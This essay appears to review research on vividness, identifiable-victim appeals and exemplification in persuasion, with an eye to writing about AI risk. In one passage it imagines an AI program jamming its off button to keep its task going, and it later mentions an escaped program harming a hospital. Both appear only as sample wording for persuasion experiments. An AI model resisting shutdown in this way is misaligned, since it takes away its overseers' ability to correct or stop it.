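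Other comparisons of video with text have had mixed results. *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023) describes a follow-up by Wittenberg with more than 2,000 Americans, in which video and text changed opinions equally. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. With 1,000 people per medium and one answer from each, the difference would be uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so an advantage of 0.08 would be easy to miss. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. It suggests that readers have to keep imagining what they read, while viewers take in images with little mental effort. If so, text could produce more vivid thoughts than video, even though it is the less vivid medium.

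A Dutch trial of an online obesity-prevention programme was more favourable to video. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports that the video version reduced both body mass index and energy intake compared with a control group, while the text version reduced only energy intake. This is weaker evidence for video than it looks, because an effect can be significant for one version and not the other even when the two differ very little. Participants also gave the video version a higher grade, but Collins and colleagues' experiments suggest they would do so whether or not it worked better.

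All of these experiments presented the material to participants, so Taylor and Thompson's point about attention applies to them too. Wittenberg's *Is the Medium Still the Message?* looked at attention directly. In five years of political posts on Facebook, videos attracted more interest than text-based news articles. But when people in a controlled experiment chose what to read, watch or share, they showed no consistent preference for video. The videos on Facebook may have done well because of their subjects, or because the platform showed them to more people. In that case, a group that turned its article into a video wouldn't necessarily reach a larger audience.

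## When vivid detail helps a message and when it harms it

Vivid messages were sometimes less persuasive than plain ones, so researchers began to look for moderators, conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. If one of the proposed moderators held up, a writer would know which sentences to make vivid and which to keep plain.

### Memory and delay

If vivid detail persuades by sticking in memory, its effect should grow as people forget the rest of the message. *Holy Guacamole, That Was Persuasive!*, a publicdefenders.us blog post for trial lawyers, describes a 1980 test of this idea by Reyes, Thompson and Bower, who used an invented drunk-driving trial. Half of the participants read vivid prosecution arguments and pallid defence arguments, and the other half read the reverse. In the pallid version of one prosecution argument, the driver knocked over a bowl as he left a party,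 and the vivid version added that the bowl held guacamole, which splattered across a white shag rug.

Vividness did not affect how guilty participants thought the driver was straight after reading. After 48 hours, it had not increased the total number of arguments they remembered, but they were more likely to remember the vivid ones. Those who had read the vivid defence were now more inclined to acquit.

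Shedler and Manis challenged this account in 1986 with their photograph experiment, in which better recall did not explain the change in people's judgments. Myers (2009), in *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*, adds that the effect appeared immediately, so it did not require a delay either. Myers considers whether hearing both sides of a case makes vivid material more persuasive, but Reyes and colleagues also presented both sides and found no immediate effect of vividness.

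Neither experiment settles the role of memory, because the researchers measured recall but could not manipulate it. A juror might forget the guacamole after two days and still remember deciding that the driver was drunk. The detail would then have worked through memory when the juror made that decision, but a later recall test would not detect this effect.

### Favourable and unfavourable thoughts

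Kisielius and Sternthal proposed the availability-valence hypothesis to explain why vividness can help a message, harm it or have no effect. According to Myers, they start, like Nisbett and Ross, from the idea that vivid information comes to mind more easily (availability), but add that the effect on a judgment depends on whether what comes to mind favours the message (valence).

Vivid detail amplifies whatever thoughts a message brings to mind. Suppose a car advertisement adds a photograph of the car on a beach. One reader thinks of family holidays and likes the car more, while another thinks of salt and rust and likes it less. If these reactions balance out across readers, the photograph's average effect is zero, even though it changed everyone's opinion.

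*Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reports experiments that support the hypothesis. Blondé and Girandola included three of them in their meta-analysis. Pictures made attitudes less favourable in two (d = −0.28 and −0.46) and more favourable in the third (d = 0.16). Each experiment had only 58 to 90 participants, so none of the three effects differs reliably from zero on its own.

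The hypothesis is also easy to fit to any result after the fact. If a vivid message fails, a researcher can always say that it brought unfavourable thoughts to mind. A fair test would first show the detail to a separate group, ask them to list their thoughts, and use those lists to predict whether the detail will help.

### Distraction and fit

Studies have not found the advantage that Taylor and Thompson expected vivid messages to have when people are free to ignore them. Myers reports that Taylor and Wood did not find it with radio messages in 1983, and neither did Shedler and Manis. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) found that when people were free to ignore a recording, the vivid version persuaded them less and they remembered less of it. When the researchers told people to pay attention, vividness had no effect on memory or agreement.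 Frey and Eagly concluded that colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors had kept half-attentive listeners from taking in the main point.

Smith and Shaffer suspected that the particular images were the problem. One of Frey and Eagly's messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because that gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Someone who pictures a foaming martyr on their flight will probably want to hear about the threat, so the image undermines the argument.

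To test this, Smith and Shaffer wrote one plain health message and two vivid ones. The well-fitting vivid version described the bone-crushing accidents, while the poorly fitting one described a drinker's reactions as slowed "to a snail's pace". Readers of the well-fitting version recalled 6.46 arguments on average, compared with 4.18 for the poorly fitting version and 4.17 for the plain one. The difference from the plain message is large (d of about 0.9), but each version had only about 14 readers. The well-fitting message also made claims that the plain one did not, such as that a sick smoker lies in bed vomiting for weeks, so the two differed in content as well as vividness.

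The second experiment measured attitudes in 288 students, using the airline topic and arguments that were either strong or weak. One weak argument was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. In the well-fitting vivid version, the threats came from "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, an image that makes the threats seem less worth announcing. The table shows average agreement on a nine-point scale.

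| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, poor fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, good fit | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Smith and Shaffer treat the last column as a measure of how carefully people thought, since careful readers should tell strong arguments from weak ones. By this measure, well-fitting detail made people think more carefully than poorly fitting detail did. Across all students, neither vivid version differed significantly from the plain one. Among students whose questionnaire answers showed they don't much enjoy thinking, both vivid versions differed significantly from the plain one, but the test of whether these students responded differently from the others fell just short of significance.

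The averages only partly fit their explanation. If well-fitting detail made people think harder, they should have agreed with the weak arguments less than readers of the plain version did (3.67), but they agreed more (3.90). The detail may simply have made the strong arguments more appealing, by a d of about 0.4. Poorly fitting detail lowered agreement with strong arguments and raised it with weak ones, each by a d of about 0.25, as expected if it distracted people from both.

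Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin proposed in 2011 that vividness helps when a writer confines it to the message's central claim and supports that claim with strong arguments. They called this figural vividness, as distinct from vividness in the material around the claim. The proposal could explain many of the early failures, because an experimenter who makes every sentence colourful makes the surrounding material vivid too. Blondé and Girandola calculated an effect of d = 0.24 from this work, with a standard error of 0.22. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the proposal still needs a larger test.

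### Effort and preferences

*Vividness Effects* (Keller and Block, 1997) explains the mixed results by how well the effort a message demands matches the effort a person gives it. If a vivid leaflet is easy to follow, someone who reads it with moderate effort takes in the whole case, while someone who studies it has effort left over and may use it to think of objections. A plain leaflet takes more work, so people who give it more effort get more out of it.

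Keller and Block found in three experiments that as people put more effort into processing a message, vivid information became more persuasive and then less so, while plain information kept getting more persuasive. In a fourth experiment, the vivid information was more demanding than the plain information. This time the plain information became more persuasive and then less so, while the vivid information kept getting more persuasive.

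This account could reconcile Frey and Eagly's result with the others if the metaphors in Frey and Eagly's vivid message made it harder to follow. But a researcher would have to measure how demanding each version is before seeing which one persuades more. The account also shows how an average can hide opposing effects. The three effects that Blondé and Girandola took from Keller and Block's experiments are −0.08, −0.17 and −0.08, which would normally suggest that vividness does almost nothing, but an advantage among casual readers and a disadvantage among careful ones could produce the same figures.

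The effect of vivid detail may also depend on what people want to believe. Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, gave participants a company's financial statements and news flashes, and paid them for accurate forecasts of its earnings growth. Some participants held a position that would gain if the company did well, and others held one that would gain if it did badly. Vivid good news raised forecasts only among people betting against the company. In a second experiment, vivid bad news lowered forecasts only among people betting on it.

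Hales and colleagues explain that people accept welcome news with little scrutiny but examine unwelcome news closely, and so notice how it is worded. If the same holds for AI, vivid wording would most influence people who don't want to believe the warning. But the participants were paid to study the news, whereas a reader who dislikes an article about AI can close it.

Attitude questionnaires may also miss some effects of vividness. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) studied product recalls and warnings about misleading advertisements. Pictures and imagery-evoking text changed people's implicit attitudes, or automatic reactions to a product, more than plain text did. This happened even when the vivid and plain messages had similar effects on the attitudes people stated.

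### The 2016 meta-analysis

Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants in total. They calculated the average effect on attitudes and on intentions (d = 0.39 for intentions), then repeated both analyses without certain groups of experiments.

| Experiments included | Attitude (d) | Intention (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.43) | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56) |
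| Without negative effects | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.56) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.64) |
| Without outliers | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Without small samples | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |

They describe these results as unchanged because every interval stays above zero. The direction is unchanged, but removing outliers cuts both averages by almost half. The second row is not very informative, because dropping only the experiments in which vividness did harm is bound to raise the average.

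The most extreme results are also poor evidence about vividness. The largest effect on attitudes, 1.82, comes from a 1976 experiment that added graphics to chemistry lessons for 40 students. The largest effect on intentions, 2.22, comes from the hepatitis B experiment, which compared a story with statistics. An effect of that size would mean a random reader of the story had a stronger intention than a random reader of the statistics 94% of the time, which is hard to believe of any short message.

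Blondé and Girandola also tested whether the proposed moderators explained the differences between experiments. The effect was larger in experiments where people recalled more, where they had more positive thoughts, and where the topic was positive. Elaboration moderated the effect only when measured by the number of positive thoughts, not total thoughts, and only for attitudes. The fit between the vivid detail and the argument was not a significant moderator.

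The recall result is based on eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. It compares the average number of items recalled across experiments, but that number depends on how many items each message contained. In at least one case, the recall and attitude data seem to come from different people. Smith and Shaffer's recall figure, 4.94, matches the average from their first experiment, on health, while the attitude effect comes from their second, on airlines.

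The result for positive topics is also doubtful. All 11 experiments with a positive topic and a measure of attitude were about products or services, and none of the 15 with a negative topic were. The simple average effect is 0.66 for the positive topics and 0.23 for the negative ones. Blondé and Girandola left another eight commercial experiments out of this comparison because they found it hard to judge whether the topics were positive or negative, although they give selling products as their example of a positive topic. Those eight have an average effect of about 0.01. Adding them to the positive group would lower its average to 0.39 and shrink the gap between the groups from 0.43 to 0.16.

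The finding on fit is no more certain. The estimated advantage of well-fitting detail was 0.09, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39, so a useful advantage remains possible. Blondé and Girandola used only the most and least vivid conditions of each experiment. Their figure for Smith and Shaffer, 0.30, matches a comparison of the plain message with the well-fitting vivid one, which leaves out the poorly fitting one. The test of fit therefore included only half of the evidence from the experiment that tested fit most directly.

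### The missing experiments

Blondé and Girandola identified 57 eligible articles but dropped 30 because they couldn't obtain the full text or the articles lacked the data needed for an effect size. They also excluded non-significant results that were reported without means and standard deviations. This probably biases the average effect upwards, since researchers have less reason to report full figures for non-significant results.

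They don't report how many of the missing results were null, but a rough calculation gives a range. The 27 included articles supplied 37 effects on attitudes. At the same rate, the 30 dropped articles would have supplied about 41. If all 41 averaged zero, and every experiment counted equally, the overall average would be

(37 × 0.31 + 41 × 0) / 78 ≈ 0.15

If half of the missing experiments averaged zero and the rest resembled the included ones, the average effect would be about 0.23. Removing outliers lowers the starting average to 0.17, and the worst case is then about 0.07. The worst case is too pessimistic, because an experiment with a non-significant result can still have found a small positive effect, and some articles were missing only because nobody could obtain them.

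Unpublished experiments are a further problem. Meta-analysts often check for them with a funnel plot, which shows each effect against its precision. Small experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and if they fall mostly on one side, the unfavourable ones may be unpublished. Blondé and Girandola's plots were lopsided in this way. They then ran the Egger test, which checks whether less precise experiments report larger effects, and got p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions. Because neither was below .05, they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion is too strong, because the test often misses real bias. Many analysts therefore use a threshold of .10, and both results fall below it.

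### Was the 1982 verdict wrong?

The meta-analysis may be evidence against Taylor and Thompson's verdict that the vividness effect is weak if it exists at all. Of its 37 effects on attitudes, 29 were positive, when chance alone would give about 18 or 19, and the average stays above zero without the outliers. The experiments behind the sceptical view were also often very small. The one that Blondé and Girandola took from Collins and colleagues, who called the effect illusory, had 33 participants, and its result is compatible with anything from a large negative effect (−0.78) to a medium positive one (0.56).

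But the two reviews hardly cover the same evidence. The chemistry experiment is the only one in the meta-analysis from before 1982, so Blondé and Girandola did not show that Taylor and Thompson had misread the early results. Older articles were also the most likely not to report means. The meta-analysis also includes testimonials and case histories, which Taylor and Thompson had already singled out as the exception. For intentions, Blondé and Girandola found larger effects with testimonials and smaller ones when researchers compared concrete with abstract information.

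A small positive average effect, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.2, would fit both reviews, since fewer than half of the effects on attitudes were significant even in the later pool. Blondé and Girandola also call the effect "somewhat weak".

For someone writing one message, the spread of vividness effects matters more than their average. The variation among the 37 effects implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.31, vividness would harm the message in about one new experiment in six, and more often if the real average is lower.

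### An AI argument with vivid detail in two places

One AI risk argument is that a future system may resist being switched off. Its central step is that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch it off. A writer could make that step vivid by writing, "A program that has to keep forty lorries moving will move none of them once the night manager's thumb comes down on the red button, so it has a reason to jam the button first." Or she could leave the step plain and add vivid detail about the developers' office, where the espresso machine hisses and a robot dog sleeps by the lift. The accounts lead to different predictions about how each version would compare with a plain one.

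| Account | Vivid central step | Vivid office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Little effect at first, more after some days, when readers still remember the reason | Readers remember the dog, which supports nothing |
| Favourable thoughts | Helps if the button recalls real accidents, harms if it recalls far-fetched films | Harms if the dog makes AI seem friendly |
| Distraction | Harms with half-attentive readers, no effect on attentive ones | The same |
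| Fit | Helps, if the argument is strong | Harms a strong argument, may help a weak one |
| Central claim | Helps, if the argument is strong | Doesn't help, and may distract |
| Effort | Helps casual readers if it makes the step easier, but may do worse than the plain version with careful ones | Makes the text more demanding, so casual readers get less from it |

None of the accounts gives a good reason to include the dog unless the argument is weak. The distraction account predicts that the button will harm the message among people who are barely paying attention, whereas the effort account predicts that these are the people it will help. An experimenter could compare the three versions among people who come across the text by chance and among people told to read it carefully. She would need about 400 people in each of the six groups, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting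 a difference of d = 0.20 between any two groups.

A writer can't wait for that experiment, but Smith and Shaffer recommend two easier tests. The first is to show people the argument without any vivid detail and check that they find it convincing. The second is to add the detail and ask what they pictured. If readers of the lorry sentence mostly describe a program protecting its task, the image fits the argument. If they describe a robot with red eyes, the writer should choose another image.

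## One named victim compared with many counted ones

Charities often build an appeal around one child, and people sometimes cite the success of such appeals as proof that stories persuade better than statistics. The relevant research is on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to respond more to one identified victim than to many described by numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1968, writing that people would swamp the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would shed a tear over a report that less hospital funding would cause slightly more deaths.

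### Ways to identify a victim

An appeal can identify a victim in several ways at once. Suppose a charity is raising money for families who lost their homes in a flood.

- It can specify who will get the money, by saying that it has already chosen a family.
- It can ask for help for a single family instead of eight.
- It can name the family or print their photograph.
- It can leave out statistics, so that readers don't think about the 4,000 other families.

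Each of these could affect donations separately, but the best-known experiments changed all four together.

### Four possible causes

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) lists four differences between identified and statistical victims that might explain the effect. Identified victims are more vivid. They will certainly die without help, while statistical deaths are only probable. They make up the whole group at risk, so 120 deaths in a plane crash are 120 out of 120 passengers, not 120 out of the millions who fly. People also usually decide whether to save them after the dangerous event has happened, when it is easier to blame someone for doing nothing.

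The researchers tested each difference with a pair of scenarios. For vividness, the victim of a road accident was either "a person" or a young secretary driving to see her parents for the weekend. For the share of the group at risk, a safety programme would save either all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange or 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on American roads. The table shows how many of 86 people gave a higher rating to the scenario closer to the case of an identified victim (one person gave no usable answer on vividness).

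| Possible cause | Rated it higher | Rated it lower | Rated both the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group at risk | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Action after the event | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side. Certainty no longer made a significant difference, but 21 thought it more important to save 25 out of 25 and only 3 thought the opposite. In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, the share of the group saved was again the only one of the four factors that seemed to matter, though its effect fell just short of statistical significance. People cared least about an earthquake victim when they saw the victim's photograph, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

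Jenni and Loewenstein's suggestion that the share of the group might explain the whole effect goes beyond their evidence. As they point out, people may have assumed that a programme that ends all the deaths at an interchange works better than one that barely changes the national total. The airport study also had only about 38 people for each version of the earthquake story, so it could have missed a moderate effect of vividness.

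### A specified victim without a story

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested how specifying a victim, without describing them, affects giving. In the laboratory experiment, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew the other student's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the other student was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew afterwards (d of about 0.6). This result is less certain than the number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to one condition, so one unusual session could shift the average.

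Their second experiment used a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity that described four families. One version said the charity had already chosen one of them for a new house, and the other said it would choose one. Neither identified which family. The 234 participants had just earned $5 each, and they gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not, a difference at the edge of significance (d of about 0.26).

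Vividness can't explain these differences, because the descriptions were the same in both versions. The share of the group helped can't easily explain them either, since one family would get the house in both cases. If the results are real, people give somewhat more when there is already a particular person to help, even if they know nothing about that person.

### Rokia and the famine statistics

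The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for a survey and could give any of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that she was desperately poor and that any money they gave would go to her. Others read figures on food shortages, for instance that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately.

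The researchers also tried to make people think more analytically. In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect before the appeal. In the third, one group of the 159 participants read both Rokia's story and the statistics. In the fourth, 165 participants first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings.

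| Experiment | Condition | Gave after statistics | Gave after Rokia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| 1 | Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| 3 | One appeal only | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| 3 | Both appeals together | $1.43 (one group) | $1.43 (one group) |
| 4 | Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |
| 4 | Arithmetic questions | $1.54 | $1.19 |

In the first and third experiments, Rokia's appeal raised about twice as much as the statistics, but most of that advantage disappeared when people saw both together. The lesson and the arithmetic also reduced the advantage, and neither made people noticeably more generous to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating any for statistical victims.

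The evidence about sympathy is weaker than the evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with donations in the group that read about Rokia without the lesson (r = .55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people per group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

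The appeals also differed in how clearly they described the effect of a gift. Rokia's description included a promise that a donation would change her life for the better, whereas the famine figures came with no explanation of what $5 would do. Some donors may have preferred Rokia because they knew what their money would do.

### Meta-analysis and replications

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average of r = .05, or a d of about 0.10. The effect was reliable mainly when the appeal featured a single victim, showed a photograph of a child in poverty, or asked for money, or when the victim bore little responsibility for the problem. Rokia's appeal meets all of these conditions, which may be why it did so much better than average.

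Even r = .05 may be too high. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the three studies in the pool with the most statistical power found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants and r = .004. They also report that Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the pool in 2023 and found moderate evidence of publication bias, with an average of .002 after adjusting for it.

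Maier, Wong and Feldman also tried to replicate the Rokia experiments, using hypothetical rather than real donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Victim type explained 0.0 percent of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent. That limit corresponds to a d of about 0.11. In the first of the original experiments, the gap between Rokia and the statistics had a d of about 0.9 among participants who had not read the lesson.

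Majumder and colleagues repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. Kogut and Ritov had asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The students offered 47 percent more to one child with a name, age and photograph than to one anonymous child, but 34 percent less to eight identified children than to eight anonymous ones. Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying victims increases giving only when there is a single victim.

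The original experiment had about 28 people per group. The replication had about 230 per group, all Americans recruited online, and found no such pattern. Out of a hypothetical $5, people offered an average of $2.75 to the identified child and $2.85 to the anonymous one, an effect size (d) of −0.05 with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13. For eight children, the averages were $2.72 when they were identified and $2.70 when they were anonymous.

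The replication team changed the children's names to American ones, slightly distorted the photographs, and capped donations at $5, whereas the Israeli students in the original study could offer any amount. Many participants in the replication offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden a difference among the most generous people. Donations were hypothetical in both studies, so the use of hypothetical money can't explain why the replication failed. Kogut and Ritov gave the replication team their materials and data but don't seem to have published a reply.

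In the replication, the researchers also identified some children as American or Russian. Participants offered less to the Russian children than to the American ones (d = −0.24). Giving a victim's name and nationality can therefore reduce donations if it makes the victim seem like an outsider.

Later results are mostly negative. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, again with hypothetical donations. In the first, people considered buying Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. They offered $64 on average when the appeal included a girl's photograph and $73 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second study, adding her name and a few sentences about her family didn't help either. In another, a personal letter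 from parents to a child who had cancer produced stronger feelings but smaller donations than a description of a hospital's work on childhood cancer.

Moche and colleagues thus found a difference in feelings but not the expected difference in donations, whereas in the study by Small and colleagues, donations differed but feelings did not differ significantly. Together, these results are hard to explain with a simple account in which an identified victim arouses sympathy and sympathy leads people to donate.

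Some researchers still find the effect under particular conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims when in a negative mood, but not when in a positive one. Real donations might also show an effect that hypothetical ones miss, since it costs nothing to promise money to everyone. Still, the best estimate of the effect of adding a photograph and a name to a typical appeal is now close to zero.

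Language models may be a poor substitute for people when testing appeals. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models with similar appeals and a hypothetical $5 to allocate. The average effect was d = 0.22, about twice Lee and Feeley's average for people, but effects ranged from 1.56 in favour of the identified victim to 0.85 against. A charity that asks a chatbot to choose between two drafts could get a strong preference that its donors don't share.

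### Donations are not beliefs

Even if the identifiable victim effect were large, it would be weak evidence about whether stories persuade people that something is true. Someone asked to help Rokia probably already believes that children in Mali go hungry and is deciding whether to give money. A reader of an AI risk message may doubt that the danger exists at all, and reading about a sympathetic victim doesn't resolve that doubt. A person could also give $5 after reading about Rokia and still learn less about the scale of hunger in Africa than someone who read the statistics and gave nothing.

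The Rokia appeal is also barely a story. It describes a girl's situation and what a donation would do, but nothing happens to her. Small and Loewenstein's letters differed only in whether the charity had already chosen a family, so storytelling could not have caused any effect they had. Conversely, a writer can tell a full story about an unnamed person, or about a village in which no single victim stands out.

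Most AI campaigners want something closer to policy support than to donations. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) measured policy support and volunteering as well as donations, and found no significant advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many. The study doesn't directly compare a story with statistics, but it gives no reason to think that identifying a victim increases policy support more than it increases donations.

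### Victims of a catastrophe that has not happened

An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, so a writer who wants to identify one might invent someone. Suppose the story of Dan Whitlock continued until the escaped program shut down the hospital where his daughter was having surgery. The story could identify her by name, age and face, but there would be no actual girl for the reader to save. Small and Loewenstein varied whether there was already a particular recipient, and an invented victim does not provide one.

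A writer could instead use a real person whom an existing AI system has harmed. She is a specified victim, but of a different event from extinction. A reader might want to compensate her, or to fix the product that hurt her, without becoming more worried about extinction. The writer would still need an argument that connects her harm to the risk of extinction.

A victim can also be identifiable before the harm occurs. In one of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios, a camper will soon be exposed to a deadly pesticide unless someone finds her. People rated finding her at least as important as finding someone who had already been exposed. Similarly, a writer could ask readers to think of their own children, who would be among the victims of human extinction. But unlike the camper, who will certainly die without help, the children may be safe even if nobody acts.

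Extinction would also kill everyone in the group at risk, the condition that did best in Jenni and Loewenstein's tests. With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction gives the same expected number of deaths, 400 million, as a disaster certain to kill one person in twenty. If the share of the group matters at this scale, people should respond more strongly to "everyone" than to "400 million". But the safety measures in those tests would have saved at most 25 lives a year, and readers may find the death of everyone harder to take seriously than the death of a few.

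*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identifying a victim can reduce help when people can blame the victim. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones. If the victim in an AI story is the engineer who ignored the warnings, readers may decide he deserved it. If the story names his company, they may want to punish that company without supporting rules for other companies.

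## How individual cases displace base rates in people's estimates

A story about a victim can leave readers with an impression of how common that kind of suffering is, even if they give nothing. News reports encourage such impressions because journalists like to illustrate a general claim with one or two of the people it concerns. An article on a new drug might state that 1 patient in 10,000 develops a rash and then quote two patients who did. The reader hears only from patients with the rash, even though hardly anyone who takes the drug gets it.

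The communication researcher Dolf Zillmann developed exemplification theory to explain what people learn from reports like this, and he examined the idea at length with Hans-Bernd Brosius in 2000. According to the theory, people judge how common something is more from the cases in a report than from the base rate, even when the report states it. Zillmann (2020), in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, describes how this works for dangers:

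1. A dangerous incident forces people to pay attention, and they store it in memory with little or no further thought.
2. If it arouses strong emotion, it enters long-term emotional memory.
3. When people later face the danger or think about it, the incident comes to mind whether they want it to or not.
4. It comes to mind more easily than abstract information, so it has more influence on their judgment, although the abstract information is usually more reliable.
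5. Emotional incidents keep this power for a long time, so their relative influence grows.

*Exemplification Theory in Health and Risk Messaging* adds a biological reason: people forget information their minds don't process as essential to survival. They would rarely process a rate of 1 in 10,000 that way.

### Two mental shortcuts

The theory draws on two mental shortcuts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. The first is representativeness. Their paper *On the Psychology of Prediction* proposed that people predict whichever outcome best resembles their impression of a case, with little regard for how common that outcome is.

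Suppose you hear that a man is shy and tidy and have to guess whether he is a librarian or a farmer. The description fits 40 percent of librarians and only 10 percent of farmers, but there are 20 farmers for every librarian. Out of 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, it fits 40 librarians and 200 farmers, so the man is five times as likely to be a farmer. Someone who guesses "librarian" shows base-rate neglect, which here means giving too little weight to how many more farmers there are. Readers of the drug article would make a related mistake if they took the two patients as representative of patients in general.

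The second shortcut is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced friends. The encyclopedia article *News Effects* explains the influence of news cases mainly by availability. People more easily retrieve information that is new or vivid, or that they have used recently or often.

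The shortcuts should have different effects when a report adds more cases in the same proportions. If people judge by availability, eight bad cases out of twenty should seem worse than four out of ten, because there are more bad cases to remember. If they treat the cases as a small sample of the whole, both sets should give the same impression. Betsch and colleagues tested this in 2015 with posts about vaccine side effects, and doubling the number of posts made no difference. That favours the small-sample explanation, at least for judgments people make straight after reading, though availability could still matter a week later.

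### How far a case should move an estimate

To call an effect of cases a bias, we need to know how much they ought to matter. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 operations, of which 100 ended badly, and you then hear about three more that ended badly. The rate rises from 10 percent to

(100 + 3) / (1,000 + 3) ≈ 10.3 percent

If your estimate rises to 15 percent instead, you have given the three cases far too much weight. It would take about 59 new bad cases in a row to justify 15 percent. You have treated the hospital's records as if they covered about 51 operations.

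Even 0.3 points is too much if the three cases are already among the 1,000, because then they add nothing to the count. It is also too much if somebody found the cases by looking for bad outcomes, since anyone who searches a large hospital will find three.

The calculation changes when there is no trustworthy rate. Suppose your estimate of 10 percent rests on only ten operations, one of which went wrong. One more bad outcome makes it two out of 11, or about 18 percent, so a shift of eight points is reasonable. Early reports of a new problem often come when data are this scarce. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who reported changes in their menstrual cycles after a Covid-19 vaccination, a side effect that researchers later confirmed.

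### Carjackings and welfare

Gibson and Zillmann tested exemplification theory with a magazine-style article on carjacking, in *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994). According to *News Effects*, some versions of the article said that fewer than 1 percent of victims died, about 4 percent had crippling injuries, 20 percent had minor injuries and 75 percent had trivial ones. Other versions gave vaguer comparisons. The article also described two carjackings in vivid detail. Depending on the version, the victims died, suffered crippling injuries, had minor injuries or came to no real harm.

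Readers of the fatal version grossly overestimated how many victims die, even when the article gave exact percentages. If the article's figures had come from 1,000 carjackings with ten deaths, two more deaths would have raised the rate only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. These readers also considered carjacking a more serious national problem than other readers did. They rated the article no less accurate, so they don't seem to have noticed how unusual its cases were.

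Accounts of this experiment differ on whether its effects changed over time. *News Effects* reports that the misjudgment of frequency grew over a week, as Zillmann's last step predicts, but Gibson and Zillmann's abstract describes the effect on perceived seriousness as stable. Both could be right, because judging frequency is different from judging seriousness. *News Effects* also cites a 1994 study by Brosius and Anke Bathelt as one of many with similar results. In this research, people based their view of an issue on the mix of cases they encountered, even when the figures contradicted that mix.

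In a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, participants read about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, the researchers told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, warned others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, which describes her as someone who abused the system, reports that the story made attitudes to welfare less positive whether or not readers had heard that she was typical.

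This is usually taken as a clear case of generalising from one person, and it probably is one. But the study measured readers' attitudes, and a reader could accept that the woman was unusual and still learn from her that the system permits such abuse. That would be a reason to think slightly worse of the system without misjudging how many people abuse it. The carjacking experiment is better evidence of bias, because readers had to estimate a proportion that the article had given them.

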